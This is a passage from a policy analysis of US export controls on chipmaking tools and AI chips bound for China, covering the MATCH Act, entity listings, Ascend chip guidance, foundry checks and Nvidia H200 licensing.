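- Allied governments have 150 days to ban those machines for the whole of China and to stop all supplies and servicing for the listed facilities. The agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
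- If an ally hasn't acted by then, the United States applies the bans to that country's exports itself.
- The law expires after five years.

The countrywide ban would cover every immersion DUV machine, regardless of its precision, and the tools that etch and fill the through-silicon vias in high-bandwidth memory. Because memory is so scarce, those tools may matter as much as lithography in the next few years.

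According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*, the tighter rules for facilities would apply to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, along with all their subsidiaries and affiliates. The US House of Representatives text adds Chinese toolmakers, which addresses the gap in components. It also covers any plant that one of these companies has ever owned, so SMIC couldn't escape the rules by selling a fab to a new firm. Foreign companies' existing fabs in China would be exempt.

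Under the bill, the United States would claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine, such as a Dutch one, if it contains any controlled American content or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. That describes almost any modern machine with a computer in it. The bill's definition of "servicing" is just as broad, and includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

Congressional leaders have attached the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. The House passed its version of the act on 22 July, and negotiators released the combined text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December. On the morning of the release, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) still reported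 that the measure might be delayed until the next year because Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad.

A weaker version of the measure stayed in the defense bill. Chris McGuire, an export-control analyst and former White House official, told Reuters that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy now (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). As of 9 December, the MATCH Act was not law but was close to passing, since the House could vote that week.

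McGuire's summary mentions tools but not servicing. Boero (2026) wrote on 9 December, in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*, that the bill threatened ASML's maintenance work in China as well as its sales. The servicing clause is the first part of the final law to check, because a ban on sales alone would not affect SMIC's existing production lines.

### How long each ban would take to show

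A rough calculation suggests that SMIC needs few lithography machines. If a 7nm-class wafer takes 50 immersion exposures and one machine completes 100,000 exposures a month, each machine supports 2,000 wafers a month. Ten machines could then process 20,000 wafers a month, and 50 could process the 100,000 that Beijing reportedly wants. ASML sold 279 DUV machines of all kinds in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

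Both inputs are assumptions, and the real number of machines could easily be twice as high. Even so, China almost certainly has enough immersion machines for a big expansion, after buying most of ASML's DUV output in 2024. Many of these machines are in fabs that make older chips, and would need upgrades for 7nm work. Moving them would also reduce China's output of older chips, which cars and appliances need. But a ban on new immersion machines would not immediately limit advanced output. Shortages of other tools, particularly inspection machines, might limit it sooner.

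A sales ban would also start late. If Congress enacts the law in December 2026 and keeps the original deadlines, allied sales would stop between May and August 2027. Buyers would stock up before then, as they did with South Korean memory in 2024. If a fab needs six months to install and test the last machines it receives, and about eight more to turn the first wafers into finished accelerators, output could keep growing until the second half of 2028 before the lack of new machines limited it.

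Ending repairs could take effect faster. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without foreign service, all the affected tools would stop working within a year. On the same schedule, that would stop SMIC's advanced lines by mid-2028, and their last processors would be finished about eight months later.

ChinaTalk itself doubts this. Most of the people who repair ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China are subcontractors or Chinese engineers whom the two companies hired locally. If the companies left, SMIC could hire the same people at higher pay. Some specialised repairs need staff from abroad, but most of the daily work doesn't.

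Parts would be a harder problem. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and an engineer has to replace it. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk found the original bill too vague to tell whether they could still deliver. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply a substitute. SMIC could also take lasers and lenses from machines in its older fabs. Chinese fabs have upgraded old ASML machines with second-hand parts, which is good evidence that they can keep many of these machines working without ASML's help.

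A slow decline is therefore more likely than a sudden stop. Machines would spend more time idle, drift out of alignment and produce more faulty dies. Fabs might hide the first effects by using stored parts, so yield would probably fall before wafer output did.

A slow decline in chip production may not be enough to constrain the PLA. If officials served the military first, the PLA would run short only once production had fallen by about 98 percent. That would take more than five years if output halved every year, and the bill as introduced would expire before then. A repair ban could still hurt the PLA sooner by holding back the civilian laboratories whose models it uses or by making it hard to replace servers quickly in a war.

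### Whether the controls slow SMIC or help its suppliers

The ban on selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China is the best evidence that equipment controls work. The Dutch government has kept the machines out of China since 2019, and SMIC's newest process still packs transistors less densely than the one TSMC was selling in 2020. The House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that controls succeed when governments apply them early and to the whole country. Rules that covered only some fabs did worse, as SMIC's 2023 phone processor showed.

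Others think the controls have backfired. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) describes a report which found that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. ASML has similarly argued that a forced blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has a reason to say so, because it would lose sales under the bill, but the mechanism is real. A fab that can buy the best machine available has no reason to struggle with a worse Chinese one. Once the fab can no longer buy the best machine, it buys from the Chinese toolmaker and sends back the production data that the toolmaker needs to improve.

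Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing already wanted its own toolmakers, since it set the goal of technological self-reliance in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, four years before the EUV ban. The goal therefore didn't come from the controls, but the controls may still have brought Chinese toolmakers customers. Beijing can use an official plan to fund research, but it can't easily use one to make a fab accept lower yields. Huawei's effort to get Chinese lithography tools into SMIC is the kind of pressure that the controls plausibly created.

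China has come closest to foreign quality in etching and deposition machines, which its fabs could buy from abroad for longest, and is furthest behind in EUV, where the ban is oldest and strictest. If bans were the main cause of Chinese progress, it should have been fastest in EUV. Progress seems to depend mostly on how hard the machine is to build. The ban may still have sped up EUV research from a very low base, but after seven years of the ban China has not built an EUV machine that can make chips.

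The two sides are also partly measuring different companies. SMIC can lose from the controls, through low yields and slow expansion, while the toolmakers AMEC and Naura gain from its orders. SMIC's losses matter more for chip supply over the next two or three years. The toolmakers' gains could matter more by the 2030s, particularly if China learns to make immersion lithography machines without foreign lenses. An allied ban on components would make that harder, which is a reason for the controls to cover toolmakers as well as fabs. A useful sign is whether SMIC uses Chinese lithography machines in volume on its 7nm-class lines, because a prototype or a single trial machine is weak evidence about supply.

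### Costs to allies and China's possible response

The MATCH Act's main targets are ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. ABC News reported an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales there. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the figure at up to $9 billion. A fifth of ASML's 2025 sales would be about €6.5 billion, so the higher estimates would mean losing nearly all its Chinese business.

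The lasting loss would probably be smaller. Morningstar thought ASML could sell most of the machines elsewhere because demand is so strong. Service income is harder to replace, since ASML can't move machines already in Chinese fabs. American toolmakers might gain a little from equal treatment, because they have already given up service work in advanced Chinese fabs.

The diplomatic damage is more certain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in November, in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, that the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten described the bill as "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd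 Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill.

ChinaTalk compares the dispute with 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. An open Dutch refusal is less likely, because the pipeline affected Europe's energy security, whereas the chip machines mainly affect the income of a few companies, and Washington has been negotiating over them for years. But a resentful ally could enforce the servicing ban loosely, and Washington relies on allied officials to know what ASML's engineers do in Shanghai.

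When House leaders moved in July to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its strongest means of retaliation is probably to restrict rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. That would hurt American and allied manufacturers within months, while the equipment ban might take until late 2028 to slow Chinese chip output.

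Retaliation might be milder because Congress is acting rather than the president. ChinaTalk cites the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, a trade restriction that Congress imposed on the Soviet Union against the administration's wishes, with little damage to relations. American negotiators could tell Beijing that the law is out of their hands. That argument would be weaker if the president signed the bill willingly, and Beijing might reasonably expect the administration to have some freedom in how strictly it enforces the rules. If so, Beijing would have a reason to threaten rare-earth restrictions during the 150 days before the allied bans begin, when a threat could still change what Washington does.

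## Restricting listed firms, suppliers and access to foreign foundries

Besides chipmaking equipment, the United States restricts particular companies and chips, and the foreign foundries and data centres that Chinese customers might use. These rules have little effect on the supply chain from SMIC through Huawei and an integrator to a PLA unit, because every sale can take place inside China. They have more effect on foreign companies, which can lose American customers, suppliers or banking services if they take part in that supply chain.

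| Tool | Link it touches | What it forbids | Whom it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Purchases by a fab, a designer or an integrator | Supplying a listed company with controlled goods without a licence | Buyers who can manage with Chinese goods |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | The company's business in the United States | Pentagon contracts with listed companies | Companies that sell only in China |
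| Foreign direct product rule and Ascend guidance | Every transfer of the chip, from design to use | Making, selling, using or servicing it without US permission | Companies with nothing to lose abroad |
| Section 5949 | Foreign sales of products with SMIC chips inside | US government purchases from December 2027 | Chinese buyers, including the PLA |
| Financial sanctions | The integrator's investors and banks | American investment or, in the strictest form, all dealings | Firms that raise and spend their money in China |
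| November 2026 rule | Foreign data centres, foundries and packagers | Serving certain customers without a licence | Chinese fabs, and data centres that use their chips |

### Lists of named companies

The Commerce Department can put an integrator on the Entity List as easily as a fab. Foreign suppliers may then need a US licence to sell to it, even for goods they make outside the United States. Shi and He (2025) give the example of Seagate in *Export Controls on Advanced Technology*, a Chinese law journal article. Seagate had to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei without a licence. It had made components for the drives in Singapore and Malaysia, but on equipment that American rules controlled.

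A server with Ascend chips also needs drives, networking and ordinary memory, so a listing could raise the integrator's costs even though its accelerators are Chinese. A listing would probably hurt 100 Trust less than most integrators, since the company advertises domestic core components.

American exporters also need a licence to sell some goods to Chinese military users that aren't on any list. The Commerce Department publishes a Military End User List, which had 71 Chinese entries in 2021, mostly in aerospace and aviation, but the Wisconsin Project notes that the list isn't exhaustive. Exporters have to identify other military suppliers themselves, which is hard when the supplier is a private computer company that also sells to finance companies.

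The Pentagon's list mainly hurts a company's American business. Listed firms can't get Pentagon contracts. Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* describes a newer law that penalises contractors that share lobbyists with listed firms. The statute behind the list covers only companies that operate in the United States, so an integrator that sells only in China may not qualify for listing, however much it sells to the PLA.

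In a December 2025 letter to the Pentagon, the lawmakers Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025) proposed adding companies to the list in fields from biotechnology to semiconductors. They reported that a PLA armoured vehicle in a 2025 parade carried a laser sensor made by LeiShen, which is direct evidence of supply. They also cited links between the founders of RoboSense, another sensor maker, and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is much weaker evidence.

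Companies can challenge a listing in court. In 2021 a federal court threw out Xiaomi's designation under an earlier law because the Pentagon's record didn't adequately show that the PLA owned, controlled or was affiliated with the company. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in September 2025.

### Financial sanctions on integrators

The Treasury has its own list of Chinese military and surveillance companies whose shares Americans are not allowed to trade. A company doesn't have to operate in the United States to be on the list, so the Treasury could add an integrator. But the trading ban wouldn't affect an integrator that has no publicly traded securities.

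The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October 2026, would require Americans to report some investments in foreign companies that work on sensitive technologies and would ban others. This might keep American money out of a Chinese chip start-up, but an integrator that relies on government contracts and Chinese bank loans has little need for it.

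Blocking sanctions would be harsher. They freeze a company's assets under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with it, and foreign banks often drop sanctioned customers to protect their own access to dollars. The PLA can pay its suppliers in yuan, so military sales could continue. 100 Trust might still lose civilian orders, because some of the state-owned finance companies that buy its hardware may have dollar business to protect.

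Even if sanctions ruined one integrator, the PLA could probably replace it. The PLA has thousands of other bidders, and it evidently thought it could manage without 100 Trust when it barred the company from bidding for a year.

### The guidance on Ascend chips

The foreign direct product rule can also apply to Chinese AI chips, because their makers probably use American software or equipment. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced how it would treat these chips.

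BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warns that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably designed or made in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 bars people from selling, buying, financing, using or servicing an item when they know of such a violation. The three chips are only examples, so the guidance almost certainly covers the newer Ascend 950 too. It doesn't cover chips below a performance threshold, such as the small processors a drone might carry, though other rules on Huawei may apply to those.

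Lichtenbaum (2025), a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that someone broke the rules. Lichtenbaum argues that BIS gave the whole industry this knowledge by publishing its opinion. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS had used the same method, listing aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of the rules. Anyone who then serviced those aircraft risked a penalty, which effectively stopped the aircraft from flying internationally.

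Unlike an airliner that needs service at foreign airports, an Ascend server on a Chinese base can run for years without leaving the building, so the guidance has little effect on the PLA. It is a bigger problem for Huawei's exports because, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, it also applies to companies outside the United States. A data centre in Malaysia that buys Ascends, or a European bank that finances the purchase, could lose access to American goods.

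BIS officials have interpreted the guidance broadly in meetings with industry. They said a company could be liable for supplying any part that someone else will put into a server with one of these chips, or for updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this reading unclear, since a company that sells an ordinary server part arguably isn't using or servicing the Ascend chip in the same server.

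BIS promises not to punish anyone who obtains one of the chips solely to analyse it, even if the analysis destroys it. Investigators can therefore take apart an Ascend 950 without risking a penalty.

### The federal ban on products with SMIC chips

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of a 2022 defence law will ban US agencies from buying electronic products or services that include certain Chinese chips. The ban covers chips from SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and their subsidiaries and affiliates, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*. Contractors may still use these chips in their own operations.

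FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed rule from the body that writes federal purchasing regulations, would apply the chip ban to even the smallest purchases. For critical systems, it would also cover products that depend on a second product with a banned chip, such as a ground station that controls a drone containing one. Bidders would have to make reasonable inquiries and certify the result. Contractors that later discovered a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it. Agencies could keep equipment they already own, and commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt until December 2028.

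The ban may achieve its stated purpose of keeping tampered chips out of American government systems, but it will do little to limit what the PLA can buy. Customers outside China provided about $290 million of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, less than a tenth of the total. SMIC could lose more than that if its Chinese customers also exported less, but most of the products they export probably use older chips. SMIC's 7nm-class lines serve Huawei and other Chinese designers, which sell few AI accelerators to US agencies. Losing foreign customers would also give SMIC less reason to avoid military orders.

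### How the TSMC dies got past the checks

Chinese chip designers don't always need SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that Huawei used the Chinese company Sophgo to get Ascend dies from TSMC.

A foundry can easily miss such a scheme. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may bar the foundry from studying a customer's design file, which might not reveal the finished chip's performance anyway. The customer can also send the dies to a separate packaging company, which may combine them into a much more powerful chip.

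In October 2023, BIS had told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was a warning sign. Huawei's Ascend die probably lacked both. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a similar process, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, Huawei's 665 mm² die would have about 44 billion. A bare die also has no high-bandwidth memory, which the packager adds later.

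In January 2025 BIS put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. It now presumes that a logic chip made on a 16/14nm or better process is a restricted AI chip. There were three ways to overcome the presumption: the designer could have US approval or meet certain conditions, the foundry could verify the finished chip itself, or an approved packaging company could verify it. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, according to the South Korean trade report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (ETNews, 2026). The Ascend die exceeds that limit, so an honest transistor count would have identified it as restricted.

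In an August 2026 letter reported by Tom's Hardware, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that a Trump administration announcement in May 2025 had left doubt about whether TSMC could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the rule's checks.

Under the interim final rule published on 19 November 2026, foundries and packagers can no longer clear a chip by counting its transistors if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers need US approval or authorisation, or the manufacturer needs a licence. According to ETNews, the rule targets Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into pieces small enough to pass the transistor count.

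The two-die design of the Ascend 950 shows how splitting could work. At the A100's density, a 400 mm² die has about 26 billion transistors and passes the test, but two of them in one package have about 52 billion and fail. A foundry that sees only the separate dies has to rely on someone else to say how many will go into each package.

The change also affects chips much too small for a data centre. A die the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030 has about 16 billion transistors, so a Chinese designer of drone processors could previously have had a similar chip made abroad after a check of its transistor count. Some of these designers will now probably go to SMIC. The rule could therefore make military suppliers more dependent on the restricted chipmakers, where they would compete with Huawei for wafers.

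A shell company with hidden Chinese owners could still gain access to a foreign foundry. Under the January 2025 rule, a designer in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as authorised if it had no Chinese parent and agreed to supply information that the foundry would pass to BIS. After April 2026, the designer also had to apply for full approval, and its temporary status would last 180 days from the application. These conditions make deception harder, but they only work if someone discovers who really owns the company.

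### Overseas data centres and the five countries

The November rule also covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could therefore use the same chip in another country.

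Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

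A Chinese laboratory with that many would need about 440 days for a single training run of a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assuming it used 34 percent of their theoretical capacity. The limit would therefore seriously hinder training a leading model abroad, but it wouldn't stop smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning or running a finished model.

The rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already provided this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt, so regulators will have to check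 that customers really use the chips for recommendations.

Advanced chips going to any of the five countries now also need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The licence requirement targets smuggling and resale more than remote access.

The data-centre limit will probably have little direct effect on the PLA. The documented military rentals are small, and the largest, the Paratera contract, went to a Chinese company. Someone worried about spying would also hesitate to send military data to a foreign data centre. The indirect effect could be larger if the limit slows the civilian laboratories whose models the PLA uses. But the limit also gives those laboratories a reason to train on Ascend chips, which would make the PLA's software more dependent on SMIC.

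### A sale that never leaves China

Ascend servers usually reach PLA units from SMIC through Huawei and a private integrator. American law may apply at every step, even though everyone involved is Chinese and nothing crosses a border.

| Step | American rule probably broken | What a penalty would change |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei sends SMIC the design files | A licence requirement for transfers inside China | Little, since Huawei is already under heavy restrictions |
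| SMIC delivers the dies to Huawei | The same requirement, plus limits on deals involving Huawei | Little, unless it costs SMIC foreign parts or service it still receives |
| Huawei sells accelerators to the integrator | General Prohibition 10, for both seller and buyer | The integrator could lose foreign components |
| The integrator supplies the unit, which uses the server | General Prohibition 10 again | Almost nothing for the unit |

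According to the BIS guidance, the first two steps probably required licences even though both companies are in China. If Huawei and SMIC had no licences, anyone who later buys, sells or uses the chip knowing of the violation also breaks American law. The whole supply chain is therefore probably illegal under American rules, and would be even if the buyer were a Chinese hospital instead of the PLA.

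In practice, only American authorities would want to enforce them. BIS can impose fines and cut companies off from American goods, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But American inspectors need China's permission to visit a Chinese factory, and prosecutors can't easily arrest someone who stays in China. A fine matters only if the company has money or business the United States can reach (Seagate had both), and a provincial integrator may have neither.

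A case against the integrator would also need proof of who made the dies, and purchase records don't include that. The US government has far more influence over TSMC than over SMIC, so enforcement will get harder as SMIC's dies replace TSMC's.

Cutting off more of SMIC's imported parts and service would be the penalty most likely to matter, and Washington doesn't need to prove a sale to the military to impose it.

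### Whether controls can single out the military

CSET argued in its study of 2020 contracts that controls on particular users would probably not keep AI chips from the PLA. Chinese military units often buy ready-made systems from private companies and universities, which can buy the same chips for civilian work. There are many possible middlemen, and chips are hard to track. CSET recommended basing controls on a chip's technical features instead, with support from allied governments. The United States took that approach in October 2022, when it restricted sales of powerful chips to China as a whole.

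Later events mostly support CSET. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, bought its H200s despite being on the Entity List. CSET was writing about American chips, which have to be imported into China. There is no import to stop with Ascend chips, so controls that try to separate military buyers from civilian ones are even less likely to work.

Controls on users may still be worthwhile if they make chips more expensive or harder to get. A military unit that has to buy through middlemen pays more and waits longer, and some sellers fail to deliver. The failed tenders that WireScreen found may be examples, though broader bans on sales to China could explain many of them. The controls probably add almost no expense or difficulty for domestic chips, because Huawei can sell to an integrator openly.

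A second argument for these controls is that they produce intelligence. Licence applications identify customers, foundries have to report on some chip designers, and contractors will have to report SMIC chips they find in government products. Investigators preparing a listing can also learn how a supplier network works. This helps with trade that crosses a border, but Huawei doesn't apply for a US licence to sell to 100 Trust, so analysts still depend on tenders and on taking servers apart to learn about such sales. Listings can reduce that evidence by encouraging military buyers to stop naming suppliers and chips in tenders. CSET's proposal to collect more open-source information would help without giving buyers the same warning.

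China rejects the controls. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever the firm is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). When a reporter asked days later about American efforts to close chip "loopholes", China's Commerce Ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, accused Washington of abusing export controls in the name of national security, harming Chinese companies and disrupting global supply chains, according to *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (闫, 2026).

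Shi and He make a more precise legal objection. They argue that American law in effect gives goods a nationality based on the technology used to make them, and that this connection is too weak to justify regulating what people do in another country. The objection is strongest for a sale inside China where the buyer, seller and goods are all Chinese. Washington has a better case for attaching conditions to an American machine, since SMIC could have declined to buy it, than to a Dutch machine that contains some American technology.

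Their article also advises Chinese companies to seek removal from a list through American procedures, or to sue in China for damages or an injunction under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Chinese customers could therefore sue a foreign company that stops servicing Ascend servers to obey BIS. The risk is greatest for companies with staff and property in China, whose cooperation Washington often needs.

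## Selling American AI chips to civilian Chinese buyers

The United States also influences the PLA's chip supply through what it lets American companies sell to Chinese civilians. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argue that such sales take business from Huawei and SMIC, while opponents argue that the sales indirectly help the Chinese military. As long as Chinese fabs can sell every AI chip they make, imports take few orders from SMIC and free up few chips for the PLA. The imports probably help the PLA mainly by improving the civilian models it adopts.

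### How the sales could weaken or help the military

The argument for selling is that a company such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, will buy Nvidia's H200s instead of Huawei's Ascends. Huawei then orders fewer dies from SMIC, both companies have less money to develop better chips, and the PLA ends up with a weaker domestic supplier. This assumes that ByteDance could have bought the Ascends. If Huawei had none to spare, ByteDance gets chips it would otherwise have gone without, and Huawei loses no sales.

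Selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies could also slow the development of Huawei's software. Engineers who have Nvidia chips keep writing programs for CUDA, so fewer of them use Huawei's CANN and help to improve it. That could hold Huawei back even if it sells every chip it makes, but only if Chinese companies get enough Nvidia chips to avoid learning CANN. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would profit from wider use of its chips, argued in written testimony to the Senate (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

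Opponents argue that a civilian company with H200s needs fewer Ascends, which leaves more for the integrators that supply the PLA. This assumes that the PLA is short of chips and doesn't already get priority. It also conflicts with the argument for selling, which is that sales take orders away from SMIC. SMIC loses an order only if nobody else, including the PLA, buys the Ascend that ByteDance passes up.

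Another objection is that civilian laboratories will use the H200s to train better models, which the PLA will then adopt. This matters only if a lack of chips is holding the laboratories back and the better models are more useful for military work.

Finally, some of the chips could reach military users through resale or rental. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to give assurances that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons. Lawmakers questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, and CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know".

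### A worked example

Suppose a country makes 800,000 AI chips a year. Its military first takes the 20,000 it needs, which leaves 780,000 for civilians. Civilians want 1.5 million, so they are 720,000 short.

The country then imports 300,000 chips, each as good as a domestic one. Civilian laboratories now get 1.08 million chips, 38 percent more than before, and the military still gets 20,000. The domestic fab still sells all 800,000 of its chips, because civilians want 420,000 more than they can get.

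The result changes as domestic capacity grows. The table assumes that civilians choose imports when they have a choice.

| Domestic capacity | Imports | Military gets | Civilians get | Domestic chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | None | 20,000 | 780,000 | 800,000 |
| 800,000 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 1.08 million | 800,000 |
| 1.4 million | None | 20,000 | 1.38 million | 1.4 million |
| 1.4 million | 300,000 | 20,000 | 1.5 million | 1.22 million |
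| 1.6 million | None | 20,000 | 1.5 million | 1.52 million |
| 1.6 million | 300,000 | 20,000 | 1.5 million | 1.22 million |

If the fab can make 1.4 million chips, civilian buyers are only 120,000 short, so the other 180,000 imported chips replace domestic ones. If it can make 1.6 million, it can meet all the demand itself, so every imported chip replaces a domestic one and the fab's orders fall by a fifth.

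Even if a Chinese fab lost civilian sales to American chips, the Chinese military would still get all the chips it wants. It might get them faster, because the fab would have idle machines available for its order. The lost sales would hurt the military only later, if the fab could no longer afford to develop its next process.

The example gives the military priority, but imports free up chips for the military only if it lacks that priority. If the fab makes 800,000 chips and cuts every order by the same proportion, the military gets about 10,500 chips without imports and 13,100 with 300,000 imported chips, a gain of about 2,600. Resale could matter as much, since the military would get 3,000 chips if 1 percent of the imports were resold to it.

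Real H200s would fill more of the gap than the example suggests. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, and Epoch AI estimates that the average Ascend made in 2026 has 0.59 times as much. By that estimate, 300,000 H200s would match the computing power of about 510,000 Ascends. That is less than the 720,000 chips civilians lack, so the fab would still sell everything it made.

### The decision to license the H200

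Nvidia would pay the US government 25 percent on its H200 sales to China, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected and called for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

The White House apparently thought that Huawei had nearly caught up with Nvidia. In a letter to Lutnick, the House China Select Committee (2025) quoted a press report on the officials' reasoning. They had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses its newer Blackwell chips. They also considered estimates that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

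The committee objected that Huawei was relying on larger numbers of weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix has 384 processors, compared with 72 in Nvidia's NVL72. The production estimate was also far too high. Huawei will probably finish about 1.3 million Ascends of all types in 2026, including only around 430,000 910Cs. If it were making several million 910Cs, it might come close to meeting Chinese demand, and H200 sales could take orders from it.

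In January 2026 the US government began considering H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The 25 percent payment became a tariff, which Nvidia pays when it brings the chips from TSMC in Taiwan into the United States on their way to China. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

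### What Beijing let in

American approval was not enough to get many chips delivered. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licences but hardly any chips had arrived.

Chinese officials told companies that month that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report in The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. This lets Chinese laboratories train on Nvidia's chips while protecting Huawei's sales for inference, where its chips are most competitive.

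The first significant deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American licence probably allowed up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

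By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Small quantities had also entered the mainland through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on these figures. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, which fits deliveries of 10,000 to each of several companies. It doesn't fit a stockpile of 600,000, since the price would then be only $4,000 a chip. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two sources believed.

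On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The forecast alone would be weak evidence that sales are over. In August, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia expected no data-centre revenue from China, but Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products in that quarter.

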